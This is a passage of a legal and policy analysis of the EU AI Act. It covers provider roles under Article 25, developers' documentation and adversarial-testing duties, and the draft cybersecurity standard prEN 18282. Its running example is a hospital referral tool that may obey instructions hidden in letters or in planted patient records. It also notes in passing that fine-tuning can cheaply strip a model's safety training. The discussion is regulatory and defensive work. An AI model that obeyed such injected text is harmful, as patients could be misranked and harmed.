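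A substantial modification has the same effect. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, that such a change must be one the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and it must either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Suppose the maker assessed the referral tool for letters from registered doctors, and the hospital's IT staff then connect it to an inbox open to messages from anyone. Far more people can now attack the tool, so the hospital has probably made a substantial modification. It would then be responsible for making the tool resistant to attack, which it had relied on the maker to do.

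A change of purpose matters most for general AI. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider of the high-risk system. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description and a batch of CVs in a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without making any technical change to the chat system. A hospital that built a similar tool to rank referral letters would also become a provider, if ranking them is a high-risk use.

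In all three situations, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, though it may have to help its successor.

Under paragraph 3, a manufacturer is the provider of a high-risk safety component if the component goes on the market with its product under the manufacturer's name, or goes into service under that name later. Suppose the referral tool is a medical device and its maker buys a second AI system, which looks for signs of cancer in low-ranked letters and alerts a nurse. The second system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm. If it is high-risk and is sold with the tool under the maker's name, the maker must make both systems resistant to attack. The paragraph applies only to Section A products, so it does not determine whether a carmaker is the provider.

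### Cases that the rules leave open

Schnurr discusses several cases where these rules give no clear answer, and argues against a broad reading of "substantial modification". CERRE's series had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These members are not responsible for the contents, but companies like them have an interest in where the boundaries are drawn.

#### A supplier replaces the model

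In the first case, a vendor sells a high-risk tool that screens job applications. The vendor then replaces the general model inside it with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the vendor planned for such changes in the initial conformity assessment. If it did not, the tool may count as a new system and need a new assessment. Schnurr points out that vendors can therefore choose how broad to make the first assessment.

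The vendor remains the provider either way, but it is unclear whether anyone must assess the new version. A first assessment that covered "any later version of the model" would let the vendor skip reassessment just when the old attack tests were no longer informative. A better plan would name the tests that each new version must pass.

Responsibility is less clear when the model developer makes the change and the product maker does nothing. Article 25 applies to any "other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system. Under a literal reading, a developer that updates a model behind an API could become the provider of every high-risk product that uses the model. That reading seems strained, because the developer often doesn't know which products those are.

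To draw the line, Schnurr recommends looking at draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. Its factors include whether an update gives attackers a new way in, makes new kinds of attack possible, or alters how probable or how harmful a known risk is. These factors suit prompt injection well. Connecting the referral tool to patients' emails would meet all of them, while correcting a spelling on its screen would meet none.

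Many small updates can also add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office could consider periodic reassessments to catch such cumulative changes, but warns that they would add to the compliance burden. That burden may be justified for attack resistance, because a maker could change prompts, filters and models one at a time without any single change looking substantial.

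#### Hospital systems that feed one another

The second case is a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Its score feeds a system that advises on anaesthetic doses and another that watches for deterioration on the ward, and the ward system's output helps allocate beds. The vendor of the risk-scoring system recalibrates it on newer patient data under a change plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia and ward systems may receive scores unlike those their vendors validated them on, and the ward system may perform worse although nobody has changed it.

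Schnurr uses the case to show how errors spread, but manipulation could spread the same way. An attacker with no access to the ward system could add a false entry to a patient's record, which might lower the risk score and so loosen the ward system's alarm thresholds.

Article 15 requires each vendor to make its own system resilient to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, so the ward system's vendor can't assume that every incoming score is sound. But none of the four vendors controls the whole chain, and Schnurr finds it unclear how to divide responsibility among the vendors and the organisation that connects their systems. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission's draft guidelines address interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines help to decide whether the combination is high-risk, but not who is responsible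 for it.

#### Staff use a general assistant

In the third case, a company gives all its employees a general AI assistant. Human resources staff still rank job candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether this use changes the assistant's purpose enough to make the company a provider. If a small change were enough, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems.

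A similar case could arise in a hospital if booking staff pasted two referral letters into an assistant and asked which was more urgent. If this is a high-risk use and makes the hospital the provider, the hospital must ensure the robustness that Article 15 requires, even though it can't inspect or retrain the system. If the hospital is not the provider, perhaps nobody has that duty, because nobody has put the assistant on the market for this purpose.

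Under the Commission's draft, a third possibility is that the company selling the assistant could owe the resistance Article 15 requires. The draft deems a company to intend high-risk uses if it presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote them. This would put the duty on the party best able to improve the assistant. It would also encourage sellers to prohibit medical and financial uses throughout their documents, and a hospital that used the assistant anyway would then be more likely to become the provider itself.

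The case is even harder when an assistant acts on its own, because it might start ranking patients as one step in a broader task without anyone having chosen to use it for that. Schnurr considers the change-of-purpose rule ill-suited to such systems because the rule presupposes a deliberate decision.

#### The state of the guidelines

The European Commission has promised guidance on these questions, but none of it appeared to be final in early December 2026. The Commission published draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026 and closed the consultation on 23 July. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, it plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Guidelines on the value chain, which will explain Article 25, were still in preparation in May. The Commission's list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, also includes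 guidelines on substantial modification. Even final guidelines will not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Who enforces the duties

National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The referral tool's maker and the developer of its model therefore normally answer to different authorities. If a weakness in the model makes the tool easy to attack, the national authority can require the maker to fix the tool, but it does not supervise the developer's work on the model.

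The amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility for a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies within the same undertaking, developed both. The same applies to AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms and search engines. The Office's authority extends to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's undertaking.

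Sectors with their own supervisors are exceptions. The AI Office does not take over supervision of systems related to products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices and vehicles, or of systems that financial institutions provide in connection with their regulated services. It also does not have sole responsibility for systems in critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border management and the administration of justice.

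If a model developer sold its own version of the referral tool, the tool's classification would therefore determine who enforced the rules. The AI Office would supervise the tool if it were high-risk only because of Annex III, and a national authority would supervise it if it were a medical device. A bank that trained its own general model and built a credit-scoring tool on it would remain under national supervision.

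Where the AI Office is responsible, it can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and give access to it, and impose fines. It can also charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company comply. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

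## What the EU requires model developers to test and disclose

The maker of a high-risk product must make it resist attack, but the model developer holds some of the information the maker needs. Two parts of the AI Act require the developer to share it. Chapter V covers general-purpose models and has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 25 covers suppliers to makers of high-risk products and takes effect with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, product makers must rely on Chapter V, which does not expressly entitle them to any attack-test results.

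### What product makers receive

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and make it available to firms that intend to build the model into AI systems. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which the table covers from the point of view of the referral tool's maker.

| Item in Annex XII | What it could tell the maker about attacks |
|---|---|
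| Intended tasks, and the kinds of system the model suits | Whether the developer had anything like clinical sorting in mind |
| Acceptable use policy | Whether the developer allows medical use |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Whether attackers can download the model and practise on it |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware and software | Which connections an attacker might use |
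| Versions of related software | Whether known flaws in that software matter |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Very little |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether an attack could arrive in an image or a very long letter |
| Licence | Whether the maker may modify the model |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions for use | Possibly some advice on a safe set-up |
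| Type, origin and curation of training, testing and validation data | A rough idea of the risk of poisoning |

None of these items is an attack success rate, or even a statement that the developer has tested the model against attack.

Article 53(1)(b) also requires, more broadly, that the documentation give product makers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. A tendency to obey instructions hidden in letters is surely a limitation, and a maker with duties under Article 15 needs to know about it. A developer that had seen such attacks succeed in most of its own tests would struggle to defend documentation that left this out. But the requirement sets no measure or format and allows developers to protect trade secrets. It also can only cover what the developer knows, so a developer that has never attacked its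 model has nothing to report.

Many developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with Chapter V. Its transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form, and signatories agree to answer product makers' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, the companion to the CERRE paper on evolving systems, Schnurr (2026) calls the form a natural starting point. Schnurr expects makers of high-risk products to need more information than it provides, because it was designed for every general model.

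Some developers already publish more than Annex XII requires. Anthropic published the injection results for Claude Fable 5.1 in its system card, but another developer could provide every item in the table without publishing comparable results.

### What the authorities can see

Article 53(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), requires the developer's technical documentation to cover the model's testing process and evaluation results. The developer must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

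Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must include its evaluation criteria, metrics and results, and its methods for identifying limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe in detail how it arranged adversarial testing by its own staff or outsiders.

A national authority investigating the referral tool could therefore ask for test results that the tool's maker has no clear right to see. Confidentiality rules would limit what the authority could pass on, so the maker might be held responsible for a weakness that the authority understood better than it did.

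### Adversarial testing under Article 55

Article 55 requires adversarial testing only from developers of models with systemic risk. Developers can lawfully release other general models without this testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others.

Even for the largest models, the testing is meant to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain.

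There is a case for including prompt injection, because one weakness in a popular model could expose thousands of clinical and banking products at once, and the definition expressly covers harm to public health. But the definition also requires the risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Prompt injection hardly meets that requirement, since older and weaker models also follow injected instructions, often more readily. An attack that manipulates one hospital's waiting list is even further from what the definition covers.

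The Code's safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, has a similar focus. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks, and their safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. Tests for these purposes mostly measure whether someone can get dangerous help from the model, so they are weak evidence that the referral tool will resist manipulation.

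Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the Code, a developer must specify which attackers its security measures are meant to stop, including insiders. These measures benefit product makers indirectly by making the model harder to steal, but they don't make it better at ignoring instructions in the text it reads, such as a letter.

Signatories report their work under this chapter to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they should submit their safety frameworks and model reports through a confidential platform. The Code requires them to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It also requires developers to assign responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*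 (2026) describes this as a division of roles within the developer, covering oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The division does not extend to the developer's customers.

#### Complaints

A product maker that thinks a developer has broken these rules can complain to the AI Office, giving reasons. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require risk-reducing measures or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

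The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its general approach is to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and use formal powers when those fall short, according to an AI Office document summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Annex XII does not list attack results, so a complaint that a developer withheld them would have to be based on the broad duty to explain limitations.

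### The 2026 changes to Article 25

The July 2026 amendment rewrote two paragraphs of Article 25. Paragraph 2 applies when a firm becomes the provider of a system that someone else put on the market, for example by changing its purpose. The original provider already had to cooperate with the new one and give it necessary information and reasonable technical access. The marked-up text from the AI Act Service Desk shows that this now includes, where relevant:

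- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the new provider's duties
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

When a company turns a general chat system into a tool for ranking job applicants, the chat system's provider must now disclose the failure modes it knows about, such as a hidden instruction in a CV that can push a candidate up the list. It may also have to give the company an account for running its own test attacks. The disclosure duty covers only known failure modes, so a provider that has never looked for them has few to disclose. In that case, access for testing is more useful to the company than documentation.

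Paragraph 4 applies to the referral tool, whose maker builds a new system from parts that others supply. The maker and each supplier must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the maker needs to comply fully with the Act. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplies, but the paragraph probably covered models already. The earlier text covered "components", and its open-source exemption did not extend to general-purpose models. Excluding them from the exemption would have been pointless if the paragraph had never applied to them.

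Unlike paragraph 2, paragraph 4 has no list of what the supplier must provide. Schnurr proposes one for Article 15 that includes possible vulnerabilities and the safeguards against them, events that may worsen performance, the scope of testing, and patches as they become available. Schnurr does not name attack success rate, but it would fit under vulnerabilities or test metrics.

Schnurr also argues that a supplier may refuse to provide anything the maker does not need to meet a specific duty. The more an input affects the product's risks, the more the maker can reasonably ask about it. By this test, the referral tool's maker would have a strong claim to the developer's prompt-injection results, since the model reads every letter, but a much weaker claim to the training code.

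A product maker cannot ask about a model update or new safeguard it has never heard of, so Schnurr recommends that agreements cover both requests from the maker and unprompted notices from the supplier. Agreements need to cover incidents in the same way, because the Act sets no separate duty for suppliers to help investigate them. If attackers manipulate one clinical tool, the makers of other tools built on the same model would want to know, and the developer may be the only company that can tell them all. Makers may also need the developer's logs to trace an attack, and those that use the model through an API usually cannot see them.

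#### If the parties do not agree

The amendment makes a breach of either paragraph punishable by a fine. For most infringements by large firms, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The new clause from the European Parliament and Council covers "providers and operators", and the Act also calls model developers providers, so the fines can apply to them.

They may also apply to product makers. Paragraph 4 requires both sides to make an agreement, so a small firm could in theory be at fault because a large developer refused to negotiate. An authority would presumably take the refusal into account, but the Act doesn't supply default terms and only allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary ones. Schnurr warns that differences in power and information may prevent the parties from settling everything by contract, and that voluntary cooperation may fail when an incident makes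 it most necessary.

Article 25 does not apply directly to vehicles, so a carmaker can receive the Annex XII documentation but has no right under the Act to a written agreement. For medical devices, the Commission can set aside duties that sector law already covers, including those in Article 25, so it could narrow the right to an agreement there too.

### Whether paragraph 2 reaches the supplier of a bare model

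During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models. The final text does this only in paragraph 4. Paragraph 2, which lists failure modes and test access, still applies to the provider that placed an "AI system" on the market. Similarly, the recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 85* page calls for close cooperation from providers of general-purpose AI systems but does not mention suppliers of models alone.

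A developer that sells only a model is probably outside paragraph 2. A product maker could still use that paragraph's list as a template for the agreement under paragraph 4, arguing that a firm building its own product needs to know about failure modes just as a new provider does.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer has supplied a model or a system. Schnurr describes a general-purpose AI system as a model plus additions such as user interfaces, safety measures and extra functions, and gives GPT as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. Many API services fall between the two. When a developer filters requests and sends some of them to a different model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1, its customers arguably receive a system. Even then, paragraph 2 would apply only if the customer had become the provider by rebranding the system, substantially modifying it or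 changing its purpose.

#### Models bought through a cloud company

Many product makers get a general model from a cloud company that hosts models from several developers. The maker has a contract with the host but perhaps not with the developer. Paragraph 4 seems to call for a separate agreement with every supplier, which is impossible if the maker doesn't know who they all are.

Schnurr recommends passing information along the existing chain of contracts instead. The referral tool's maker would ask the cloud company for injection results, and the cloud company would get them from the developer. This would be easier to run, but paragraph 4 gives the cloud company no express right to demand anything from the developer. The maker might not get the results unless the cloud company's contract with the developer secures that right.

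### Suppliers that rule out high-risk use

A system provider can avoid the cooperation duty in paragraph 2 by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. If a hospital ignored that restriction and became the provider of a high-risk system, it would have no right to the documentation, information about known failure modes or test access that would help it make the system resistant to attack.

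This lets cautious suppliers forbid certain uses in their terms of service, which may cost them less than preparing technical documents for customers they will never meet. The rule is reasonable because a supplier can't sensibly support uses it has forbidden. But the prohibition doesn't protect patients if a hospital breaks the contract.

Paragraph 4 contains no opt-out. Schnurr thinks suppliers should still be able to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, as evidence that they never entered into a contract about a high-risk product. The exclusion would not count if the supplier had marketed its model for such uses, or had known of a particular use and accepted it. The text of the Act does not require courts to follow this recommendation, which would also give developers an incentive to avoid learning what their customers are building.

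### Models with downloadable weights

Chapter V exempts some open-source developers from preparing the documentation that product makers receive. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. Models with systemic risk do not qualify. The European Commission also excludes models whose licences forbid commercial use or require large users to obtain a separate licence, so a model can have downloadable weights and still not qualify.

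Article 25(4) also has an open-source exemption, but it doesn't cover general-purpose models. An open-source developer may therefore owe no Annex XII documentation to product makers in general, yet need a written agreement with each one that uses its model in a high-risk product. It may not know who they are, because anyone can download the model without contacting the developer.

Schnurr's interpretation mostly removes the problem, because a supplier would have duties under paragraph 4 only if it had a direct contract with the maker about the high-risk system, and downloading a file under a public licence would hardly count. This is practical, but the words that deny general models the exemption would then matter mainly for developers that also sell support or hosting. Alternatively, the developer could publish standard terms and test information alongside the licence, and the maker could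 accept them in writing, but the information would then be the same for a hospital tool and a computer game.

The maker of the referral tool could test an open-weight model without the developer's help, since it could attack its own copy in any way it liked. But it would not have the developer's test findings or any warning about attacks discovered later. The developer could release a corrected model but could not install it in the maker's product.

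Exempt developers must still publish information on their model's use. According to the European Commission, this must at least describe the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations. As under Article 53(1)(b), serious weakness to prompt injection could count as a limitation, though the Commission's guidelines do not mention it.

An open-source developer also has less freedom to rule out high-risk uses. Its licence must generally allow use for any purpose, but may include proportionate safety restrictions in areas where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on unsupervised emergency triage might be allowed, but a ban on every high-risk use to avoid paperwork probably would not be, and the developer could lose its Chapter V exemption.

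### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Article 25(5) protects trade secrets and confidential business information, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 3 covers product manufacturers and requires no disclosure, so the reference may be a drafting error for paragraph 4. Read literally, the text lets a developer invoke trade secret protection against a firm that has taken over its system, but not against one that is negotiating a written agreement. Few developers would accept that reading, and as Schnurr points out, Recital 88 states that suppliers should not have to compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets, which other EU and national laws protect in any case.

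Anthropic and OpenAI have both published attack success rates for some of their models, so it is hard to justify keeping these rates secret. Withholding the text of successful attacks is easier to justify, because anyone who obtained it could use it against every product built on the model.

Schnurr suggests sharing information according to its sensitivity. A developer could publish a general description of its tests, disclose detailed results to product makers under a confidentiality agreement, and give the most dangerous material to a regulator or a trusted third party. For the referral tool, an independent laboratory might run the developer's secret attacks and tell the maker only which types succeeded. The parties could arrange this by contract. Sending the material to a regulator instead is harder to reconcile with paragraph 4, which requires assistance to the product maker, and Schnurr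 thinks it would need official guidance.

### When fine-tuning makes a product maker a model provider

A product maker that modifies a general model can become the provider of the modified version and take on Chapter V duties itself. This is separate from becoming the provider of an AI system. The Act doesn't say how large the modification must be. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines require a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and offer an indicative test based on computing power:

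modification compute > original training compute ÷ 3

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. If the referral tool's maker fine-tuned such a model on old letters using 10²⁰ operations, the fine-tuning would fall below the threshold by a factor of 100,000.

As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the model has 100 billion parameters, one pass through 170,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10⁸ operations, or about 10²⁰. To reach the line of 10²⁵ operations in one pass, the maker would need 17 billion letters of that length.

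If a maker doesn't know how much computing power went into the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general model. Even the lower threshold is more than 300 times the amount in the example.

A maker whose modification is large enough to give it a model developer's obligations has to document only that modification, and its copyright policy and training data summary cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the maker must notify the Commission and carry out adversarial testing under Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

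The amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether its safeguards survive. *BadLlama* showed that safety training can be removed cheaply. Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that such a change significantly altered systemic risk. It would have more trouble applying the rules to a fine-tune that weakened a model's resistance to prompt injection, since that is not clearly a change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

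When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the customer supplies the data but the developer keeps the weights. Under the guidelines, control of the weights is an important factor in deciding who made the modification. If the developer counts as the modifier, the customised version remains part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer's documentation duties may extend to it. A product maker would benefit from asking whether the developer has tested the customised version or only the original model.

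The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the one-third test, and said it might change its approach as technology develops. The test appears to be unchanged as of early December 2026, and the Commission's *General FAQ* still states that not every fine-tune creates a new model.

For now, almost every firm that fine-tunes a general model for a hospital or bank will stay below the threshold for Chapter V duties, so Chapter V will not require it to document how fine-tuning changed the model. If the firm sells the fine-tuned model to another maker of high-risk products, that maker will have to get the information through a written agreement under Article 25(4).

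## How a general duty becomes a test with a pass mark

The referral tool's maker may get the developer's attack success rates through a written agreement, but the agreement won't establish which rate is low enough. The technical standards that should define the AI Act's "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity were still unfinished in early December 2026. The draft cybersecurity standard seems likely to give makers a method for choosing a pass mark rather than set one for them.

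### From a request to the Official Journal

The process starts when the European Commission asks for a standard. It sent its first request on AI in 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the standards bodies of 34 countries. The current version, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects, with separate entries for robustness and cybersecurity. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". This wording allows a numerical pass mark but doesn't clearly require one.

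CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and anyone can comment during a public enquiry. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only this citation makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. A maker that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Makers can ignore the standard, but they must then show by other means that their level of protection is appropriate.

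The European Commission described its review of draft standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under its checklist, a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. When officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. A cybersecurity standard that let every maker choose its own pass mark might face the same objection.

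If the Commission rejects a standard, it can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. It told the Ombudswoman that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Who sits on the committee

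National standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers at the time of the reply. They advise on the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and don't write the text.

Four organisations that receive EU funding also take part, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The small-business organisation chairs the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

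Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudswoman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. It also argued that industry should have a central role because companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of standards. The questionnaire doesn't settle the dispute, because a headcount can't show who wrote the drafts. An "independent" expert might also be a consultant with industry clients, which is why the campaign group had asked for consultants to disclose their clients.

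A company that sells AI products has an interest in a flexible pass mark, and if the committee chooses one, outsiders can't easily find out who argued for it. In an April 2026 letter, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing approved harmonised standards. The court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

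Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of standards is meaningful, but she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request, which does not oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything.

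### What is finished

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had published one of the requested standards, according to European Parliament Research, and the rest were in development. The published standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. A maker could therefore follow it and still sell a referral tool that obeys hidden instructions.

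The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it again. The Commission has also proposed replacing the regulation that governs European standards, which Adach (2026) welcomes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

Less is settled about robustness than about cybersecurity. An undated list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, has accuracy and robustness as part 2 of a planned "trustworthiness framework". In the site's list for 2026, part 2 is about transparency instead. The committee has evidently rearranged the work, and the robustness standard was still unfinished in October.

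The Commission has not requested any standard for general-purpose models. It points their developers to the Code of Practice, but following the Code doesn't give a presumption of conformity. So even when the product standards are finished, the maker of the referral tool will have no matching standard to hold the model's developer to.

A maker can't fill the gap with just any existing standard. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found it unsuitable for the Act's quality-management duty, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), published by ETSI, a third European standards organisation, sets a baseline for the security of AI models and systems. It may be useful in practice, but the Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC alone, so makers can't count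 on it for a presumption of conformity.

### The cybersecurity draft

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, lists 15 July as the end of the public enquiry and sells the draft from €149.80 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The text may still change in response to the comments.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has the maker describe how and where the system operates, then identify its weak points and the threats to them. The maker then decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the results. For each main type of attack named in Article 15(5), the draft groups the measures under the Article's five aims, from prevention to control.

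Some of the definitions suit the referral tool better than others. "Data poisoning" includes poisoning the data that a system retrieves while in use, so a false note planted in a patient's record would count. An "adversarial example", however, must contain a "small perturbation" of a normal input, which describes a few altered pixels in a scan better than a hidden paragraph of instructions. Prompt injection probably belongs under a separate heading on threats to generative models. That section is about a page long, while the measures against data poisoning take up about two pages.

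The draft has a clause on acceptance criteria, and its scope includes "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. But the clause fills only part of a page, which leaves little room for separate limits for triage, credit scoring and other uses. According to the introduction, the level of protection depends on the system's purpose, setting and foreseeable misuse. The introduction also lets a provider replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure, if the provider justifies this in its technical documentation. A single maximum attack success rate for all high-risk systems would be hard to fit into this approach, so the provider will more likely set its own limit and have to defend it.

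Even so, a maker that follows the draft can't just run some attacks and report that few succeeded. The testing part covers which attacks are relevant, what the attacker is assumed to know, and which events in a product's life should trigger new tests. If the referral tool's maker assumed that attackers knew nothing about the tool, it would at least have to record that assumption where an assessor could challenge it.

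### Whether the level should stay open

In the draft, CEN and CENELEC give several reasons for leaving the level open. Security techniques for AI are still developing and are more mature for some types of system than others. How well a measure works depends on the data, the model and the setting, and no measure can remove all risk. The draft therefore aims for proportionate, evidence-based mitigation without offering guarantees.

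Another reason to avoid a fixed number is that the standard would have to list the attacks it covers. Makers could then tune their products to that list, which Nasr and colleagues found protects poorly against an attacker who adapts. An outdated list might also keep its legal effect for years.

Critics accept that the level must vary but think the standards should do more to help makers choose it. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that "robust" has no usable meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The kidney cancer study tested its system with six kinds of adversarial attack and reported how often they succeeded. The tuberculosis study trained a system on Chinese chest X-rays and tested whether it still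 worked on American ones. Both tested robustness, but a good result in the tuberculosis study would not show whether the system could resist an attack.

Tamponi and colleagues also criticise the Commission's own research centre for wanting a small number of standards that apply across all sectors yet are precise enough to guide particular uses, which they consider hardly feasible. The Commission's request offers a solution, because in it the Commission expects standards to give makers at least a range of technical options to choose from. Tamponi and colleagues think neither the existing nor the planned robustness standards do this well enough. Most of them cover only neural networks and treat them as if they were all alike.

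They propose keeping the general standards for shared principles and terms, and adding standards for each domain that list the disturbances to test for. They also propose a repository of tests and benchmarks that makers could help to update. For clinical text tools, the list could include hidden text in referral letters, so that no maker could overlook it. This would improve the choice of tests, but someone would still have to decide how many failures to tolerate. The paper calls for guidance on thresholds but does not suggest any. It also addresses robustness in general, and it appeared six months before the cybersecurity draft, which answers part of the criticism by requiring each maker to analyse its own setting.

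The line between the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements is also vague. Nolte and colleagues, in the conference paper on Article 15 mentioned earlier, argue that both demand resilience against disruptions to a system's performance, and they try to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research. The overlap could cause practical trouble now that each requirement has its own standard. A garbled scan and a deliberately altered one may produce the same wrong ranking, and a maker needs to know which standard's tests apply.

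Other researchers have tried to turn the Act into a list of checks without waiting for the standards. For resistance to attack, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists one check, which is whether the maker conducts adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities. A maker could pass this check by showing that the testing took place, whatever the results were. The paper doesn't present its list as complete or binding.

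### The Cyber Resilience Act route

The new Article 42(3) lets makers of some products meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, so they won't need the AI standard for cybersecurity. That law's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. That is nine days after the AI Act's duties begin for uses such as credit scoring.

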